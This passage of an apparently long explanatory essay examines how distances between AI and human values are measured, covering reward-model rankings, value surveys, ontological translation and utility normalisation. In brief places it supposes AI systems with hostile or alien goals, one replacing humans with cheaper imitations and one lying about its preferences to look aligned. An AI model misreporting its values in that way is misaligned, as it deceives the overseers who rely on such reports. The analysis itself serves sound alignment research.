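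The choice of distance can also change whether a model looks close to people or far from them. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) compares models with human experts on a survey about security, not values. The models look close to the experts by Jensen–Shannon divergence, but most look far away by a score based on chi-squared, because they too often choose options that experts rarely choose. For example, suppose 0.1% of experts and 5% of a model's answers choose one option, and all the rest choose a second. One minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.98, which looks like near-perfect agreement, but the chi-squared score, 1/(1 + χ²), is 0.29.

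0.98 is probably the better description if the rare option is harmless, but the lower score is more useful if that option is outcome d from the four-outcome example.

### Reward models and a ranking of everything

Developers train many language models using a reward model, a separate network that scores possible answers and is supposed to stand in for human preferences. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compares ten reward models with rankings from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two subjects from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. The site combines the votes using the Elo system, which was designed for rating chess players. The data contain about 1.8 million votes by 12,515 users on some 7,500 subjects, including gravity and sliced bread.

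The researchers had each reward model score every subject as an answer to the question of what one thing, person or concept is the greatest ever, then compared the resulting ranking with the human one using Kendall's correlation. The correlation averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Between two different reward models, it averaged 0.55. In terms of Kendall distance, a typical reward model puts about 36% of pairs in the opposite order to people, and two reward models order about 22% of pairs differently.

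People ranked the universe first, for example, while its average rank among the models was 320th. Human sexual activity was 45th for people and 5,913th for the models, and "Black people" was about 202nd for people and 6,591st for the models. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful answers has led reward models to give low scores to any mention of sex or of certain groups, because such mentions are common in the rejected examples. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it well above the bottom.

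Whether 36% is a lot depends on how often two users disagree, and Christian and colleagues had no data on individual users. If each user departs from the overall ranking on 10% of pairs, independently of the others, two users disagree on 18% of pairs, and a typical reward model disagrees with a user on 38%, about twice as many. If each user instead departs from the overall ranking on 30% of pairs, two users disagree on 42%, and the reward model disagrees with a user on 44%. The published correlation fits both cases, so the model could be far outside the human range or could disagree with users only slightly more often than they disagree with one another.

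The tasks also differed somewhat. Users saw pictures and could answer by personal taste, while the models scored short answers to a question about greatness. Christian and colleagues also found that reward models don't score "worst" as the opposite of "best", since some answers, such as "depends", score well on both questions. A ranking from one question therefore isn't enough to establish what a reward model values.

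In a sequel, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced some of the differences between reward models to the language models they were built from. Reward models based on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference appeared even when the training data and procedure were identical.

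The sequel also compares the underlying language models directly. If two models give a word probabilities p and q, its score is:

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The second bracket is, up to scale and an added constant, the reward that would turn the first model's policy into the second's. The first bracket prevents the result from being dominated by words that neither model would ever use. For a question about the greatest thing ever, the change from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model scored 0.50 for "Freedom" and −0.39 for "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model.

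This shows that models trained on the same human preferences can still differ in what they value. It doesn't show which of them is closer to people, because nobody asked a human sample the same questions.

### Asking what an AI should value

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025), in *ValueCompass*, surveyed 112 people in seven countries about 56 values, such as freedom, wealth and national security, from a standard psychological list. Each person considered one of four situations in which an AI assists somebody, for example a doctor. Five language models answered the same questions in eight wordings, and the researchers averaged the answers across wordings.

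Their main measure is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. They reduced each answer to agreement or disagreement and coded disagreement as 1. If they followed the usual convention, the score is:

F1 = 2B/(2B + M + H)

B is the number of values that both the model and people reject, M is the number only the model rejects, and H is the number only people reject. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score across countries, 0.529, and GPT-4o-mini had the lowest, 0.405. Every model scored lowest for India, between 0.235 and 0.345.

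Shen and colleagues describe some of the mismatches as alarming, but F1 can be low even when two sides mostly agree. If people reject 10 of the 56 values and a model rejects 20, including 8 of the same ones, they agree on 42 values, or 75%, but the F1 score for rejected values is 0.53. The F1 score for endorsed values would be 0.83.

The second measure, the Manhattan distance, avoids this problem. Here it is the absolute difference between the model's average answer and the average human answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of these distances were below 0.1 for Germany, while many were above it for India. However, only four people answered for each combination of country and situation. If people's answers typically vary by one point on the five-point scale, the average of four answers will miss the true average by about 0.1, so a model that agreed perfectly with the population could still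 appear to be about 0.1 away from it.

A preprint by Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reproduces the form, which asks people how far they agree that AI assistants should align with each value in the situation described. People could answer that an AI should not pursue wealth or pleasure and still want both for themselves. The best-known mismatch, that people endorse national security and models largely reject it, is therefore a disagreement about what an assistant should care about. It could arise even if the person and the model considered national security equally important.

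### Learning a person's values from examples

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can infer what people value from what they choose. A model reads about a user who repeatedly picks one kind of AI assistant over another, where the two kinds differ in both a moral value and a superficial feature. For example, the user might pick assistants that avoid harm and use formal language over ones that promote justice and use informal language. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose a formal assistant that promotes justice or an informal one that avoids harm.

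The nine models followed the moral value in only 30% of about 105,000 trials, and each did so less than half the time. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. In follow-up tests, telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the rate to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The rate for tradition was exceptionally high, at 51%.

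The test resembles Mirage, in which a reward function agreed with the true one almost everywhere the coverage distribution reached. A reward for avoiding harm and a reward for formal language score the options in the examples identically, so their Pearson distance is 0 there, but it is 1 on the test options. Because the examples fit both rewards, following the superficial feature, formal language, isn't a logical error. It is a mistake only if people usually choose assistants for moral reasons, and someone picking software to review contracts may not.

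People checked the materials but didn't take the test. In one check, people who knew which value a user preferred predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time. The models also did well when the researchers told them the values, so neither result is comparable with the 30%. People who had to work out the value from examples might follow the superficial feature too. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

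Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about the model's own values, because the task is to predict what another person wants. A model could do that well without having the goal of satisfying those wants.

### Is any of these models outside the human range?

None of these studies uses the distance between individual people as a yardstick.

| Study | What the models did | Comparison | Distance between individual people |
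|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Ranked moral statements | Procrustes similarity, rank correlation | Used to find groups, not to judge models |
| Christian and colleagues, 2025 | Scored possible answers | Kendall's correlation | No data on individuals |
| Christian and colleagues, 2026 | Scored or produced words | Between models only | No human sample |
| *ValueCompass* | Rated what an AI should value | F1 score, Manhattan distance | Not part of the comparison |
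| *Deep Value Benchmark* | Predicted a user's choices | Share of trials that follow the value | People did not take the test |

Without that yardstick, a correlation of 0.29 or an F1 score of 0.53 can't establish that a model's values are outside the human range. A model that matches a national poll almost perfectly may still be outside that range, because a mixture of everybody's answers may be unlike any one person's.

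The table also contains little evidence about how models act. Rankings of principles and ratings of values are statements, and a reward model's scores influence training without determining what the trained system does. Norhashim and Hahn (2024), in *Measuring Human-AI Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, came somewhat closer to measuring behaviour by repeatedly giving GPT-3.5 short stories in which a character can act morally or immorally, such as waiting for a late colleague or driving off without her. But the stories are imaginary, and the model's answers are judged against the action each story's author labelled moral, so there is no human disagreement to compare them with.

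Zheng and colleagues cite research showing that models' stated values don't always match their behaviour, and treat their own results as describing only priorities. The finding that models don't work harder for outcomes they say they prefer is further evidence of this gap. People have the same gap, so a fair comparison would compare what models say with what people say, and what models do with what people do.

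The data for a proper yardstick already exist, at least for statements. Zheng and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of people, 595 pairs in all, to find their three groups. Somebody with access to the sorts could turn these correlations into Pearson distances and calculate each model's distance ratio. They should use single runs of the model, because an average of ten runs contains less noise than one person's sort. For GPT-5.1, they would also need to repeat the calculation with several wordings of the prompt, and the ratio might well be different each time.

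## Whether alienness can be read off a distance

If somebody did that calculation and found that a language model was typically twice as far from people as people were from one another, would its values be alien? In the comments on Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), one reader expected the AIs we are building to be more alien than literal aliens. Another replied that language models are "extremely human, not alien at all", because they learn from human writing and come to represent language much as the brain does. They then argued about whether a language model would be stranger than alien children raised on Earth by television and the internet.

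Their argument is mostly about how machines think. The reader who considers language models human also says that two agents with identical models of the world could have different reward functions and kill each other. A distance between value functions couldn't settle this argument, because it measures only how much agents disagree about what is worth having.

### Opposition and strangeness

A machine that wanted the exact opposite of what a person wants would be at the maximum Pearson distance from that person, 1. It would be terrifying but easy to understand, since anyone who knew the person's values could predict its choices by reversing them. A machine that cared only about the number of paperclips would be at about 0.71, provided that worlds with more paperclips are on average no better or worse for the person. Its distance is smaller even though its values are stranger, since the first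 machine's values concern the same things as the person's.

The Pearson distance is undefined for a machine that is indifferent between all outcomes, because the formula divides by zero. Skalse and colleagues leave such a reward function at zero, which makes its distance from every other function half the maximum, or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, a machine that wanted nothing would be closer to people than one whose wants were unrelated to theirs.

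One can reply that opposition is the right thing to measure, because safety depends on what a machine would do to us. Carlsmith points out that image-recognition systems make mistakes no person would make, yet can be reliable enough to use, and he thinks AIs with alien motives might be similar. But he also considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to stop machines smarter than us from seeking power, which is a good reason to report strangeness separately from opposition.

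The four-outcome example shows how this could work. If we subtract each valuer's average utility, all three sets of utilities are combinations of two simpler preferences:

P = 2.25v + u

Q = 2.25v − u

R = −0.5v + u

Here v is a preference for a, b and c over d, with values of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and u is a preference for a over c, with values of 1, 0, −1 and 0. Because v and u are uncorrelated, their contributions to R's squared deviations add up. The total is 5, of which 3 come from v, where R is opposed to P and Q, and 2 from u, where R agrees with P. Overall, R is opposed to P, but it contains no preference that is absent from both P and Q.

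Now add a valuer Z, with utilities of 3, 0, 3 and 2. P, Q and R all place b exactly midway between a and c, whereas Z's only concern is that b is worse than both. This table divides each valuer's squared deviations between preferences that P shares, preferences that P has in reverse, and preferences found in neither P nor Q:

| Valuer | Pearson distance from P | Shared with P | Opposed to P | In neither P nor Q |
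|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Z | 0.71 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| R | 0.91 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| P's exact opposite | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If "alien" means unlike anything P or Q cares about, Z is the only alien here, even though R is further from P.

The extra numbers also have problems. The split between shared and opposed preferences depends on how we divide P's values. If we treat them as one preference instead of two, 42% of R's squared deviations oppose P, none are shared with P, and the other 58% are unrelated to P. The last column doesn't depend on this division, but it depends on who belongs to the reference group, and it would be zero for every valuer if Z were a person in that group. With four outcomes, three people with sufficiently different values can account for every possible preference. A realistic test would need far more outcomes than people, or a distance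 that accounts for directions in which no person varies.

Another possible measure is how much we would have to add to a description of human values to describe the machine's. If the machine's values were the reverse of ours, we would need to add only one word. However, "make paperclips" is also a very short description, so a machine with only that goal would count as hardly strange at all. This measure is closer to how hard a mind is to explain than to how much it differs from ours.

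### Leaving out an outcome

The order of Q and R depends entirely on outcome d. These are the Pearson distances when we leave out one outcome at a time and weight the others equally:

| Outcome left out | P to Q | P to R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| a | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| b | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| c | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| d | 1 | 0 |

Without d, P agrees with R about every choice and with Q about none. The measure's swing from one end of its scale to the other reflects this real difference, so the swing alone is no reason to think the measure worthless.

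The best reply is to choose outcomes that the agent might be able to bring about and then report how sensitive the result is to their weights. Q is closer to P than R is whenever d gets more than about 1.6% of the total weight and a, b and c share the rest equally, so two people who disagree about whether d should get 5% or 25% can still agree that Q is closer.

Leaving out one outcome at a time also shows which of the listed outcomes the answer depends on. It can't identify outcomes that nobody thought to list, and a machine with new abilities may create some.

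### What is cheap in the universe

In an online discussion of how far various values are from ours, one commenter argued that we can't judge a value system by what it recommends without knowing how many resources each good takes to produce. Suppose a value system recommends filling the universe with hedons, or units of pleasure. If a hedon takes a thousandth of the resources needed for a unit of eudaimonia, or human flourishing, those values may be very distant from ours, but if it takes a millionth, they could still be close. The commenter concluded that we must either make assumptions about the universe or measure the distance between utility functions instead of recommendations.

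Measuring utility functions doesn't avoid the problem, because we still have to choose which worlds to compare. Suppose a person values a unit of flourishing as much as 100,000 units of pleasure, and a machine values it as much as 10. Suppose also that the amounts of the two goods vary independently across possible worlds, and that pleasure varies more if it takes fewer resources to produce. For example, if a unit of flourishing takes 1,000 times as many resources as a unit of pleasure, the amount of pleasure varies 1,000 times as much as the amount of flourishing.

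| Cost of flourishing relative to pleasure | Person would produce | Machine would produce | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Flourishing | Flourishing | 0.05 |
| 1,000 times as much | Flourishing | Pleasure | 0.70 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | Pleasure | Pleasure | 0.05 |

The utility functions are the same in every row. The distance changes because the goods that vary most have the most influence on the correlation.

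Two agents can agree completely on what to produce and still have different values. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* gives the example of an alien that wants as much computronium (matter arranged for computing) as possible. The alien builds an AI that wants to calculate pi and fills the universe with computronium to do it. The commenter would call this AI accidentally aligned with the alien.

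We could compare the exchange rates directly. The person's rate is 10,000 times the machine's, whatever either good costs. This works for two goods with constant rates, but it is harder when extra units become less valuable or when there are thousands of goods. We can instead calculate the distance at several possible costs. Today's costs are not enough to judge a powerful machine, because it might invent a much cheaper way to produce pleasure, which could move us from the first row of the table to the second.

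### Describing both agents in the same terms

So far the valuers have all ranked the same outcomes, but a machine may not divide the world into the outcomes that people do. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) discusses a related problem that arises when an agent changes its ontology, or model of the world. An agent that has learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer have a definite meaning.

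He solves this by translating each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into probabilities over several old states. The old utility function then gives every new state a utility. To find a good translation, he also looks for one in the other direction and tries to make each model simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate back, we should get nearly the same result as predicting it in the new model. The two models should also predict the same observations. A program searches for the pair of translations that minimises the total KL divergence between these predictions.

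He tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The program improved random translations step by step and reached several different solutions that small changes couldn't improve. The best of ten runs matched the old ends with the new ends and made the new middle place about equally likely to be either of the old middle places. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right end.

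That seems sensible, but de Blanc acknowledges that one could stretch plausibility a little and have the agent stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than it expected. The right end and the fourth place from the left were the same place in the old model but are different places in the new one, and the original goal doesn't determine which the agent wanted. Suppose another machine has always used the five-place model and wants to stand at the right end. With equal weights on the places, the distance between the two goals is 0 if we translate the agent's goal as the right end and 0.79 if we translate it as the fourth place.

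He calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also requires both models to have the same possible actions and observations, so it couldn't be applied directly to a person and a language model.

Giving both agents the same descriptions in English, as surveys of language models do, may not solve the problem, because the same word may mean different things to each. Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, describes Yudkowsky's view that an AI which cared about keeping humans around would have its own idea of what "humans" are. It would replace us with something that fitted this idea but needed fewer resources. That AI and a person could both give "humans survive" the highest rating on a questionnaire.

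A questionnaire can fix this by asking about cases where the two concepts might differ. It could list survival in our present bodies, survival as simulations, and replacement by simple programs that imitate us, instead of a single outcome in which humans survive. If a machine groups these cases as people do, we have some evidence that it shares the concept.

People disagree about how serious the problem is for language models. The reader of Bensinger's essay who calls the models extremely human thinks they learn much the same internal representations as people do. A critic in the same discussion replies that showing this would require comparing the concepts themselves, and knows of no satisfactory study that does so.

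### Values nobody could recognise

We can translate between two models only if we know both, and with an unfamiliar mind we may know only its behaviour. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in essays from the 1970s that this limits how foreign we could find another mind. Any behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires, much as it fits many combinations of planners and reward functions. To choose between them, an interpreter has to assume that the other mind is mostly consistent, mostly believes what is true and mostly wants what is worth wanting, all by the interpreter's own standards. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. If no such interpretation works, Davidson thought, we have no reason to believe that the creature has beliefs or desires at all.

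Davidson's argument implies that we can't recognise values as values if they are too alien. Suppose a machine moves pebbles all day. If the pebbles form a wall that keeps water out, we can say that the machine wants dry ground. But if we can't find any purpose in its movements, we have no more reason to say that it has strange values than to say that it is broken.

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that what we can recognise doesn't determine what exists. He imagined people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They couldn't understand much of what ordinary adults think, but they would be wrong to conclude that nobody could think it. We may be in the same position towards some other mind.

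Another objection is that interpretation requires much more agreement about facts than about goals. We don't share the goal of a machine that buys steel, repairs its tools and turns everything it can reach into paperclips, but we can easily interpret it because it has true beliefs about steel and chooses sensible means to its end. Davidson's argument therefore rules out, at most, values that we couldn't describe, which leaves hostile values possible.

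We might also detect a preference without seeing its appeal. If the machine ranked patterns of pebbles consistently and chose sensibly between gambles on them, we could fit utilities to its choices and calculate their distance from ours. This would work only if we divided the patterns into the same kinds as the machine does. If it cared about a feature we couldn't perceive, its choices would look random to us, and the fitted utilities would be mostly noise. The distance would then be near 0.71, or we would conclude that the machine was indifferent. The strangest values might therefore produce a middling distance or none at all, so researchers should report any systems whose choices they couldn't fit.

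### Units of preference

As with Ana and Ben, two agents' choices between gambles don't show whose preferences are stronger, even if both agents rank the same outcomes. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) look for a fair way to put such agents' utilities on a common scale.

A similar problem arises for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to take account of how much is at stake under each. Under average utilitarianism, it would be wrong to halve average well-being to quadruple the population, while under total utilitarianism it would be wrong not to. We need a common scale to weigh these wrongs against each other.

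Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider methods that rescale utility functions so that some statistic is the same for all of them. They judge the methods by a principle of equal say, under which theories that seem equally likely to be true should have equal influence on decisions.

Equalising the gap between the best option and the average fails this test. Suppose one theory counts most options as good and a few as terrible, and another is its mirror image. The theories should have equal influence, but the first has a much smaller gap between its best option and its average, so equalising the gaps stretches its preferences much more. Equalising the gap between the average and the worst option has the opposite bias.

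Equalising the range between the worst and best options treats mirror-image theories fairly, but it can give too much weight to a theory that someone thinks is very unlikely. Suppose Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. If the ranges are equal, a lie is as bad under absolutism as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under utilitarianism. Sophie therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family, and even if she were only 0.000001% confident in absolutism.

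Equalising the variance reduces this effect. The absolutist theory puts nearly every option near one end of its scale or the other, so its variance is large relative to its range, and the rescaling shrinks its values more. Two formal arguments also support this method.

In one argument, a theory's influence is its distance from complete indifference. If we treat a theory's n utilities as a point in n dimensions and use ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest point that gives every option the same value is the theory's average utility repeated n times. The distance between the two points is the square root of the sum of squared deviations from that average, so for a fixed number of options, equal influence requires equal variance. If we add up the absolute differences instead, we have to equalise the average absolute deviation from the median, and if we use only the largest difference,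 we have to equalise the range.

The other argument is based on voting power. Suppose we become very slightly more confident in a theory, without knowing how confident we are in the others. We would then expect our decisions to improve by that theory's standards. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that, given several assumptions about ignorance and symmetry, only equal variances make this expected improvement the same for every theory. If we count only the chance of changing a decision, and not how much the change matters, we have to equalise the average absolute difference between pairs of options instead.

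The Pearson distance already follows their advice, because it gives both utility functions the same variance before comparing them. But the first argument gives little independent support for doing so, because straight-line distance is one of its premises. The second argument is about sharing influence over a decision, and nobody has to give a machine an equal say. It is also less clear why that argument should bear on how similar two agents are.

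In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong says that his work with the same three philosophers on this problem failed in a certain sense. He adds that, unless one agent decides everything, a method that always picks an efficient compromise can neither ignore irrelevant options nor be immune to lying. Lying could also distort a distance based on a machine's own reports, since R could appear almost identical to P by claiming to hate d.

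*Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* tests methods for cloning indifference, which means that listing an option twice shouldn't change the result. Variance fails. If we list d twice, P's standard deviation rises from 3.96 to 4.45, while its range stays at 10. The usual remedy is to give each copy half the weight, but then somebody has to decide when two outcomes count as the same.

We also have to choose the set of options over which to equalise variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that rescaling separately for every decision can lead to recommending B over A, C over B and A over C. Separate rescaling also prevents a theory from treating some decisions as more important than others. They prefer to rescale once, across all the options somebody might face, weighted by how likely each was before any evidence came in. Comparing people with different expectations then requires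 using the same probabilities for everybody.

Leaving out d also has a less drastic effect if we rescale the utilities only once, using all four outcomes. When we then compare a, b and c, P is 0.21 from Q instead of 1, because they disagree little about those three compared with how much they dislike d. However, P is now 0.26 from R, although both gave the three outcomes 10, 9 and 8. R's utilities vary so little overall that a one-point gap counts 3.5 times as much for R as for P after rescaling. We can't tell from choices between gambles whether R cares more about that gap than P does.

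Regret avoids the problem because it is measured only in the units of whoever bears the loss. But averaging these losses over many people again requires a common scale. Dividing each person's loss by their gap between best and worst gives everyone the same range, which is the method that led to such bad advice for Sophie.

### What a figure would have to state

A distance could support a claim about alien values if it came with enough information for somebody else to check it:

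- **Outcomes:** the full list, in the words shown to both sides, with the effect of leaving out each one. It should include outcomes that the agent could bring about only with new abilities, and cases that test whether both sides mean the same thing by the same words.
- **Weighting:** how much each outcome counts and why, including any assumption about what is cheap or likely. If the conclusion changes at some weight, the report should give that weight.
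- **Equivalence class:** which differences the measure ignores, such as scale, zero point or the timing of rewards, and in which environment. Whether a machine that is rewarded for late buses has the same values as an ordinary passenger depends on this choice. The exact formula is also necessary, since two valid distances may agree only up to constants.
- **Reference group:** whose distances from one another serve as the yardstick, how the researchers chose them, and how much of the machine's variation lies in directions in which no person varies.
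- **Error:** how far apart two measurements of the same person or machine are. Estimates as noisy as the STARC ones for Reacher couldn't support a claim about alien values.

In an example with invented figures, researchers ask a language model and 300 randomly chosen Canadian adults the same questions about 500 equally weighted outcomes, and ignore differences in scale and zero point. By Pearson distance, the model's median distance from the adults is 1.8 ± 0.2 times the median distance between two adults. Leaving out any one outcome changes this ratio by less than 0.1, and most of the difference comes from preferences opposite to the adults' rather than from concerns that none of them has. Anyone who thought the outcomes were too mild could add worse ones and repeat the measurement.
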